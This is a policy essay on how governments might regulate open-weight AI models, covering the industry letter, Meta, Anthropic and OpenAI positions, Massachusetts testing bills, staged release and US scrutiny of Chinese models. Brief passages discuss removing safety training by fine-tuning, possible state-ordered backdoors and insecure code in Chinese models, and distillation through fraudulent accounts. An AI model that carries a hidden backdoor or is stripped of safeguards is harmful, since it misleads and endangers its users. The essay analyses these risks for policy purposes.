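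OpenAI's decision to sign the letter about open weights is harder to explain, because cheap open models compete with its main business. Forlini suspects that OpenAI fears the government deciding which models companies may offer. The company had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and a ban on Chinese models would give Washington more practice at such decisions. If Forlini is right, OpenAI signed partly to protect its closed models.

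These businesses share an interest in plentiful models and little government involvement, and the letter is general enough for all of them to sign. AI News noted that it included no specific legislative proposal. The long list of signatories shows that many companies use open models or sell to those who do. It is poor evidence about safety, because signatories including DoorDash and Pinterest have no special knowledge of the subject.

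### Meta's changing policy

Meta has changed its practice twice since it began the Llama series in February 2023. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a failure, and Meta later admitted that it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to raise some of its test scores. The company then reorganised its AI research at great expense. The first model to result was Muse Spark, released in April 2026, and Meta kept its weights private. At first, outsiders could use it only through Meta's app and website, apart from selected partners, who had access to a private preview. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

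Meta returned to open release on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for personal computers. It had distilled them from Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*) and published them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers.

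Meta released the small model on generous terms, but the licence for the larger one, which cloud companies would most like to sell, is much tighter. A business with more than 20 million dollars in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before it offers the larger model to others as a service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot set the same threshold for Kimi K3.

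Zuckerberg says Meta is returning to openness on principle, because power over AI should not be concentrated in a few companies. Nolan suggested that Meta may also be trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Constellation Research pointed to customers who face rising AI bills and want more control over their models. These motives are compatible, but the timing fits the commercial ones well. Meta closed its best model while trying to catch the leaders and returned to open release while still behind them.

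Meta has been more consistent in its advice to governments than in its own releases. In 2024 it asked NTIA to support open models, while conceding that some models should stay private. It signed the July 2026 letter even though its own best model was closed, so it evidently valued the freedom to publish weights even when it was not using it. In the August essay, Zuckerberg went further, calling for looser American limits on training data, continued access to foreign open models, and no policy that delays American releases by even a month. He would keep export controls on chips.

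Zuckerberg also responds to the worry that release is irreversible. He proposes that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it engineers, so that it could repair critical systems before the finished model came out. This head start would be very useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the model after release. But he doesn't propose letting officials stop the release if the repairs take too long.

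This position rests on a theory about the balance of power. Zuckerberg writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He thinks cybersecurity works the same way, since widely available AI would help to secure every system. However, a court gives both sides a chance to answer before anyone decides, whereas an attacker gives no notice and has to find only one weakness that the defenders have missed. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. He would have governments control physical materials, and he would change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", though by then the weights that helped to produce those examples might be on thousands of computers.

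Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users can modify the model, and that the model met the company's own release criteria (Mint, *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, 2026). Fine-tuning can undo such training, so the training makes misuse harder but not impossible.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He asked governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development. His objection also applies to the developers of closed models.

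### What supporters ask governments to do

The signatories want governments to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid imposing limits early, though they name no sums. The first two requests would partly offset the weakness in the software comparison, because they would let people outside the largest companies train their own models. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days after the letter, calls for regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nearly 200 start-ups had already written to President Trump on 22 July to oppose a ban on Chinese models, saying a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few American suppliers.

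Supporters mostly want the state to pursue people who misuse a model, not restrict its publication. Zuckerberg suggests that developers help the police identify these people. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot help when the culprit runs it on a private machine, so the police would have to find that person by other means, as they would for a crime committed with ordinary software.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes an antitrust safe harbour that would legally protect AI developers when they cooperate on safety or against theft and distillation. In return, any developer that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may arrange among themselves, and according to Just Security, it is too unclear for company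 lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other AI companies about security problems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have raised this problem for years.

The schedule is meant to help people who build on American open models plan ahead. American companies release these models irregularly, so many builders choose Chinese ones. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American models 36.5 per cent.

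The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. They must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. The institute cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the lag is similar on other tasks, a year-old closed model would be worse than what people can already download. To compete, a developer would have to publish roughly the equal of its flagship from a few months before, and would lose some sales by doing so. The release would add little risk, though, if it only matched a Chinese model already in circulation.

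This trade differs from the letter by making publication depend on passing a test. Its effect would depend largely on what happened when a model failed. If the developer could skip that release and keep its antitrust protection, it could easily avoid its side of the bargain. If it still had to publish something on the scheduled date, it would be tempted to release a model weak enough to pass but of little use to anyone.

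## The case for testing every highly capable model, open or closed

A government can also apply the same rules on dangerous capabilities to open and closed models. Supporters of this approach would keep open-weight models legal as a category, but require developers to test any sufficiently capable model before release. The tests would check whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and whether it is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developer and users intend. Less capable models, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

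### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

Anthropic set out this position at length in a statement Dario Amodei wrote a few days after the open letter appeared. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may well increase these risks, because nobody can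 monitor or withdraw open models.

Banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither fear. It wouldn't affect a secret military model, and anyone who wants to attack others is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. Amodei concedes that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

Amodei instead asks the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and make safety tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models. The first two measures mainly address his first fear. He argues that Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips, and that distillation lets them partly make up for the shortage. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a critique by the law firm Mishcon de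 Reya, objects that Anthropic itself sells models to the US government for defence. On this view, Amodei's argument concerns which state should hold the capability, so it may be good American policy without being an argument about safety. That seems right about the first two measures, but the safety tests would apply to American models too.

Amodei accepts the open letter's call for targeted laws on distillation and its points about access, customer control and, for at least some uses, competition. But he rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, but defending a population would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation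 Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

Amodei wants to settle such questions with pre-release tests, which can answer them only in part. A test can show how much a model helps someone make a virus, but not how fast a country could produce a vaccine, which depends on factories and regulators. Officials would still have to decide how much help is too much. Amodei doesn't propose a limit or say who should run the tests or what should happen to a model that fails.

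### How OpenAI's position moved

OpenAI had already told NTIA in 2024 that developers of the most expensive models should assess them before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, which gave it a business reason to oppose a ban on open weights. *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), an unofficial summary of the announcement, describes the release as a way for governments and frontline organisations to run OpenAI's models on their own infrastructure, alongside its closed ones.

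By July 2026 OpenAI was asking for a federal framework. A spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but wanted it governed by national rules that would let the United States evaluate new models quickly and get the most powerful ones to cyber defenders. OpenAI did not explain how those rules would treat a model that anyone can download. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described the company's preferred route as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards while the federal government builds a national standard.

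When the open letter appeared without OpenAI's name, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* grouped the company with Anthropic and Google as the closed-model leaders with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, but it could still want tests for the most capable models, since the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions.

OpenAI may since have moved further from its 2024 advice. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, wrote in September that the company was lobbying for national rules that would exempt start-ups and open-weight models. If the exemption covered even the most capable open models, OpenAI would have abandoned that advice. But this is a single trade-press analysis, and OpenAI may have meant to exempt only weaker open models.

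### The two Massachusetts bills

Amodei considers mandatory testing close to a consensus. It has some support in Congress, where Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July for a pre-deployment testing framework, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But supporters of testing can still disagree about who should do it, how often, and what the public should learn, as Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly have at the state level.

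In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI backed opposing bills in Illinois (Fortune, 2026). The bill OpenAI backed would have protected developers from liability for some disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Both companies then supported a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and annual reports on independent testing (SoylentNews, *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*).

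OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in July over a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months, and OpenAI's did not. Axios gave no bill numbers, but two Senate texts from the same month show a similar contrast. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* is the closest match to OpenAI's version, but it includes civil penalties, which Axios' account implies OpenAI's version lacked. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment of 23 July, resembles the version Anthropic endorsed but calls for more frequent tests.

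| | Senate No. 3178 | With the amendment of 23 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same |
| What developers report | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Also a risk report at least every 180 days |
| Outside checks | None yet; a commission studies audits and reports by March 2027 | A yearly audit of compliance, and an independent evaluation of the models' risks at least every 120 days |
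| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |

The Massachusetts Senate passed the 120-day requirement in July as part of an economic development bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, while Massachusetts wanted to take the engine apart and rebuild it every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defenders. As of late August, neither the House nor Governor Maura Healey had accepted the provision. In September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* listed OpenAI and Google among the provision's opponents.

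Fowler has a point about the burden, since the evaluators may examine a developer's most capable models and question its staff. The warning about delay is weaker, because the two texts require a developer to publish its own report before or at release but not to wait for an outside evaluator. Ryan also notes that the state could not use the evaluator's findings to halt development.

That also means the bill Anthropic praised falls well short of the pre-release testing Amodei asks for. The bill covers open-weight models, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying". But it doesn't require outside tests before release, when they would be most useful for such models. An evaluator might find a serious danger three months after a model came out, which would be too late if its weights were public.

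The bill also departs from Amodei's proposal by using a compute threshold, rather than capability, to decide which models to cover. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so the bill would not cover it. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model would also escape the duties unless its own computing reached the threshold.

Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed an earlier House version that required only a yearly compliance audit. They argued that no recognised standards or licences for AI auditors exist, and that Massachusetts should first study whether such audits are feasible. Senate No. 3178 roughly followed that suggestion. The amendment gives the attorney general a year to develop standards for evaluators, but the duty to hire them could begin during 2027, perhaps before anyone has defined who qualifies.

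### Release in stages

Staged release would produce findings while the developer can still act on them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Mira Murati's AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this might work. One stage it recommends is letting customers fine-tune models that the provider hosts. The company sells this kind of access through its Tinker service (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)), and it published its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026.

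| Stage | What it is for | What the developer can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected defenders query the model on the developer's servers | Finding and patching weaknesses before attackers have the model | Which attacks the model makes easier, and how fast defenders can respond |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it, without receiving the weights | Building tools that detect and block attacks | What the model can do after specialised training |
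| Vetted safety researchers examine and alter its internals | Studying how it fails, under controlled conditions | How easily safeguards come off, and what the model can do without them |
| The public uses it under monitoring | Preparing society for wider use | How people actually try to misuse it |
| The developer publishes the weights | Full freedom to run, study and adapt the model | Only what users choose to report |

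Thinking Machines says that at each stage the developer should choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports. A model may stay at an early stage and never be published, or it may become safe to publish later if defences improve. But developers also have to move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn from a model loses its value once attackers have a better model.

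The company admits that it hasn't decided what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next. It also hasn't settled how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society is ready, though it plans a more detailed framework. The company makes all these decisions itself. Until it publishes its conditions for stopping, outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed its policy or just released the model when that suited its business.

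Inkling's release was only a partial trial of the method. Four outside organisations tested the model beforehand, but its weights were already available at its public debut, so there was no period of monitored public use. Thinking Machines justified this by marginal risk, having concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material danger beyond that of existing open-weight models. The Massachusetts texts use a stricter comparison. They disregard information from a model only if the public can already get much the same information from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so a developer could not claim that exception by citing a rival's weights.

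Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* also suggests that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users. This would help researchers who need the actual weights, but it would be fragile because a single recipient could leak them to everyone.

### How a neutral rule can stop open releases

The main objection to giving open and closed models the same tests is that only closed models can use request filters, monitoring and account closures to pass. A rule might therefore prevent the release of open-weight models without mentioning them. Critics who suspect regulatory capture are worried about this effect.

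Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the test measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers using existing public tools can complete 50 of the 200 dangerous tasks on an examiners' list. The government will tolerate an increase of 20, so a model fails if attackers can complete more than 70. Two developers each have a modest model and a strong one, equal in capability to the other developer's. One developer sells access, and the other publishes weights. With refusals removed, attackers complete 55 tasks using either modest model and 120 using either strong one. The closed developer's safeguards reduce these numbers to 50 for its modest model and 58 for its strong one.

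| What the test measures | Modest, closed | Modest, open | Strong, closed | Strong, open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, with refusals removed | Passes (55) | Passes (55) | Fails (120) | Fails (120) |
| Danger in the form of release | Passes (50) | Passes (55) | Passes (58) | Fails (120) |
| Ability to monitor users and revoke access | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The capability test applies equally to open and closed models. Examiners can fine-tune a model to comply with harmful requests and then measure what it can do, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. But closed developers have good reason to resist making the test a condition of release. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them. A strict capability limit could keep such a model from everyone, including vetted defenders.

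No open-weight model, however harmless, can pass a test that requires its developer to be able to monitor use and revoke access. A legislator who adopted such a test would in effect ban open weights, even though its wording treats open and closed models alike.

The hard case is a test that measures how dangerous a model is in the form in which it will be released. Such a test allows weaker open models but blocks a strong one, even though a closed model with the same abilities passes. Supporters can fairly argue that the open and closed releases differ in danger.

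This reply depends on an accurate figure for the closed model. Filters fail, thieves may steal weights, and developers make mistakes. Mishcon de Reya points out that in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was running closed models with deliberately reduced refusals and took around ten days to identify the problem. If these risks raised the strong closed model's figure from 58 to 75, that model would fail too. A fair test would therefore have to examine the developer's security and internal use as well as the public service.

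Open-weight developers might also build safeguards into the weights. Thinking Machines cites early research in which developers removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The models did worse on tests of harmful capability but kept their unrelated abilities. Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio on other training methods that might make open releases safer. If such methods brought the strong open model's figure down to 65, it would pass both the capability test and the test of how dangerous a model is in the form in which it is released. It is too early to count on this, because a capable model might work out what its developer removed, and when Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's test score fell only modestly.

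A third reply is that small developers would be exempt. Mishcon de Reya considers an exemption based on capability the right structure, but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone. The exemption also protects small developers only partly. A start-up that adapts a large company's open-weight model may not have to run tests itself, but it loses its supply of models if the large company can no longer publish them.

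### Why testing would have to be global

Amodei concedes that effective testing "would need to be global", so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because preventing biological weapons made with AI is in China's interest too.

That is plausible for biology, since a pandemic would spread across borders, but less plausible for cyberattacks, which governments use against each other. Amodei's other two measures are also meant to hold back Chinese developers, and Beijing might reasonably distrust a proposal for joint safety rules from people who want to cut off its supply of chips.

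Without an international agreement, a national rule would work much better for closed models than for open ones. If the United States stopped an American company from publishing a dangerous model, it would gain time only until a foreign developer, such as a Chinese one, published an equivalent. Attackers could then download that model instead, and the American rule would mostly disadvantage American open-weight developers. Keeping untested foreign models off American hosts would have the same weakness Amodei sees in banning businesses from using Chinese models, because neither would restrict the people he is worried about.

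## The case for restricting Chinese models, and how far a national restriction reaches

Some American lawmakers and companies would restrict Chinese models even if they passed safety tests, because they think it also matters who built a model. OpenAI gave the US government an early version of this advice in March 2025, in its comments for the AI Action Plan. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models because the Chinese government could compel the company to manipulate them. It also proposed that countries with the freest access to American chips ban Chinese equipment and models that violate users' privacy or create security risks.

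OpenAI soon explained that it didn't want to stop people using models like DeepSeek's. It wanted other countries to get American computing power on condition that their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. Its original wording was broader and didn't distinguish DeepSeek's app from its downloadable weights. The app sends users' data to China, but a company that runs the weights on its own servers sends DeepSeek no data.

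### The House inquiry and three companies

The fullest official case for treating Chinese models differently comes from Congress. On 29 April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened a joint inquiry (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published their findings on 20 November, with some evidence in a classified annex.

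Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a US-based provider's infrastructure. These include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Cheng (2026) noted in *China's cheap AI flood* that Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap", though the company told CNBC that its AI runs primarily on American models.

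DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it treats their outputs as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks each model file against a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. These precautions are sensible, but a hash only confirms that the file is the one the developer published and can't reveal a flaw that the developer put there.

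Anysphere went furthest, because it built its flagship product on a Chinese model. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It may also have another reason, since SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the competing Grok models, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* pointed out.

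Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", and three examples chosen by investigators can't show how common such use is.

### Checking the figures on adoption and price

To measure the use of Chinese models, the committees rely largely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens requested by OpenRouter's American customers went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because they exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

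OpenRouter's records could also overstate the use of Chinese models. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a marketplace for switching between models naturally attracts people looking for low prices. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported a much smaller figure from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend. In July, 6.1 per cent of the businesses that paid for AI were paying for a platform that serves open and Chinese models. Both figures can be right, because Ramp counts a business once however much it uses, while a single heavy user can account for billions of the tokens OpenRouter counts.

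The chairmen's letter to Anysphere contains a more doubtful figure, that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1 per cent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. Those numbers closely match a December 2025 study of OpenRouter's traffic, in which Chinese open models reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks but averaged about 13 per cent over the year. If the numbers came from that study, the chairmen presented the highest weekly shares on one marketplace as a share of global use.

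Later counts from OpenRouter are higher but hard to reconcile. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* put the Chinese share of all tokens at about 61 per cent in mid-2026, while Cheng reported that Chinese models processed more than four times as many tokens as American ones. If both figures applied to the same period, American models would have processed about 15 per cent of tokens at most, leaving nearly a quarter for models from other countries. The two counts probably cover different periods or classify models differently.

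Another common measure is Qwen's share of new models adapted from existing ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* puts it at 69 per cent of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, and National Law Review puts it at roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face. These counts include hobbyists' experiments that nobody else uses, so they show what developers like to work with better than they show what the economy depends on.

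The committees found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That figure compares the most extreme pair, so it isn't typical, and customers care about the cost of a finished task. If the cheaper model needed three times as many tokens for the same task, the gap would shrink to tenfold. Uren noted that the committees didn't calculate what it costs a company to run the weights itself, though many of the users they worry about do this and so aren't counted. The saving is still clearly large enough to explain why companies adopt Chinese models.

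### Dependence

The chairmen argue mainly from the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese suppliers of telecoms equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect Chinese AI models to spread the same way and to be harder to remove, because a developer can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They add that China is pursuing this outcome. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

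The comparison with Huawei fits poorly in one respect, because a telephone network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. Anysphere needs Moonshot only to get the next version of Kimi. By the chairmen's own account, replacing a model can take months, while replacing the Huawei equipment took years.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives the weights away and creates dependence by selling the technology around them, as Huawei did with telecoms. That may be true for a country that buys Chinese cloud services along with the model, but not for Airbnb, which runs Qwen with an American provider.

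The dependence argument is more convincing about American developers than about their customers. If free Chinese models take the customers that an American open-weight developer would need, there may be no good American model to switch to if the Chinese releases stop. They might stop, because Moonshot's licence now requires some large users to negotiate separate terms and Beijing has proposed export controls on models. However, Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, judged that Beijing was not shutting off the supply for now. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese government leverage even without any deliberate effort by Beijing.

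### Censorship and hidden flaws

Chinese law requires AI services to follow the Communist Party's line on politically sensitive subjects, and some of that bias remains in the models' weights. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models used for comparison. This bias matters a great deal in a school or a newsroom, but hardly at all in handling a guest's refund request. Users can also reduce it by fine-tuning. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on topics the original avoided.

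A deliberate flaw would be worse, because nobody would know to look for it. Moolenaar told Jones that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". There is little public evidence of this. The best-known example is CrowdStrike's discovery that R1 wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, which could easily be an accidental effect of training a model to avoid those subjects. The committees themselves conclude that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren called this "a bit handwavy", since it applies to AI systems from anywhere.

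Supporters of restrictions can answer that a backdoor isn't equally likely from every developer. A Chinese developer may have to obey a secret order from its government, which would gain from a backdoor in American software. This is a reason for caution where a single failure would do great harm, such as in a power grid or a defence contractor's code. It is a weak reason to stop a restaurant from sorting its reviews with Qwen, and it doesn't establish how often the Chinese government gives such orders.

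### Distillation and the published evidence

Another objection based on origin is that Chinese developers allegedly copied American models through distillation, so anyone who adopts the resulting models rewards the copying. The chairmen also argue that copying can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

Anthropic published the most specific accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic described how it had linked the accounts to the companies, using evidence such as network addresses and request patterns, but didn't publish the logs. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the select committee earlier that month.

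The government then repeated the accusation. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reported that in April the select committee accused China of "industrial-scale fraud" against American developers. A week later, a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns" run through proxy accounts. On 22 July, the head of the White House science office stated that Moonshot "may have" operated a covert platform for distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). By November, the chairmen wrote that federal investigations "have found" such conduct by major Chinese developers. The evidence may have improved in between, but outsiders can't tell because they cannot read the logs or the classified annex.

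Anthropic could see its own traffic, so its claim that the accounts existed is fairly credible. The committees go further and claim that much of China's apparent progress "rests on" what its developers extracted. The published numbers aren't enough to test that claim. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 6.8 billion tokens. Motif Technologies trained a much smaller model than Moonshot's on 12.5 trillion, over 1,800 times as many. Still, a small set of excellent worked answers can matter a lot in the last phases of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without those answers, and no outsider has the data to do it.

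The borrowing is also less one-sided than the accusation suggests. Sequoia Capital reports that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data, and discusses Thinking Machines' Inkling in this context. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the lawmakers criticise American data-labelling companies for selling training data to Chinese developers. The committees also want American open-weight developers to get "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren said this would amount to a framework for domestic distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to welcome.

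### Three kinds of ban

When news reports say that a country has "banned DeepSeek", as they often do, this can mean that it has blocked the app or website, kept the company's products off government machines, or forbidden people to use the downloaded weights. Blocking the app stops personal data from reaching China. A rule for government machines protects official information and, if it covers the weights, also guards against hidden flaws in them. Only a ban on using the weights would do much to reduce private companies' dependence on Chinese models.

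| Place | Action | Kind of ban | Effect on private use of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | In January 2025 the data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | App and service | None |
| South Korea | In early February 2025 several ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers; later that month the privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads of its app, until late April | Government machines, then app | None |
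| Taiwan | From January 2025 the government barred DeepSeek from agencies, and soon from public schools and state-owned companies | Government machines, broadly defined | None for ordinary companies |
| Australia | In February 2025 the government ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek products, applications and web services | Government machines | None |
| United States | An order made public in October 2026 barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies | Government machines | None |

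The Italian and Korean regulators acted under privacy law. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority found this answer wholly inadequate. In South Korea, existing users could keep using the app, and it returned to app stores after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Neither regulator had any reason to object to an Italian or Korean company running R1 on its own server, since personal data would stay on that server.

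Australia's order and Taiwan's rule are less clear in borderline cases. A department that ran R1 on its own machines, for example, would send no data to China, but it would arguably still be using a DeepSeek product.

The House committees mostly propose a much wider version of the government ban. Their 12 recommendations include keeping all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping agencies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. The committees don't propose a general ban on private use. In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose these models for practical reasons and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses.

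The rule for contract work could still reach far. A programmer at a defence contractor who used Cursor's Composer 2 would be using a model derived from Kimi, perhaps without knowing it. The committees therefore also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models that went into a product, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Someone would still have to decide when a derived model stops being Chinese. Composer 2 uses Chinese weights that an American company trained further, while a model like Inkling has no Chinese weights but might have learned partly from a Chinese model's outputs.

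The Trump administration has considered a milder step, a "name and shame" rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 comes closest to banning the weights themselves. It would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, with prison sentences for violations.

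### What US law can do about published weights

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Export controls, the tool Washington has used most against China's AI industry, do little about models that are already public, because they govern what leaves the United States and Chinese weights are coming in. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading what it publishes. A business using Chinese models can still violate export controls in some cases, for instance if an engineer pastes controlled technical data into a chatbot that runs in China.

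American model weights do leave the country, but US export rules exempt them once they are public. Under the Export Administration Regulations, information counts as published when its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, and published technology is generally outside the regulations. In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first export control written for model weights, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It expressly excluded the weights of any published model, as *The Open Weight Paradox* and King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* both explain. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models was possible partly because Anthropic still held the weights.

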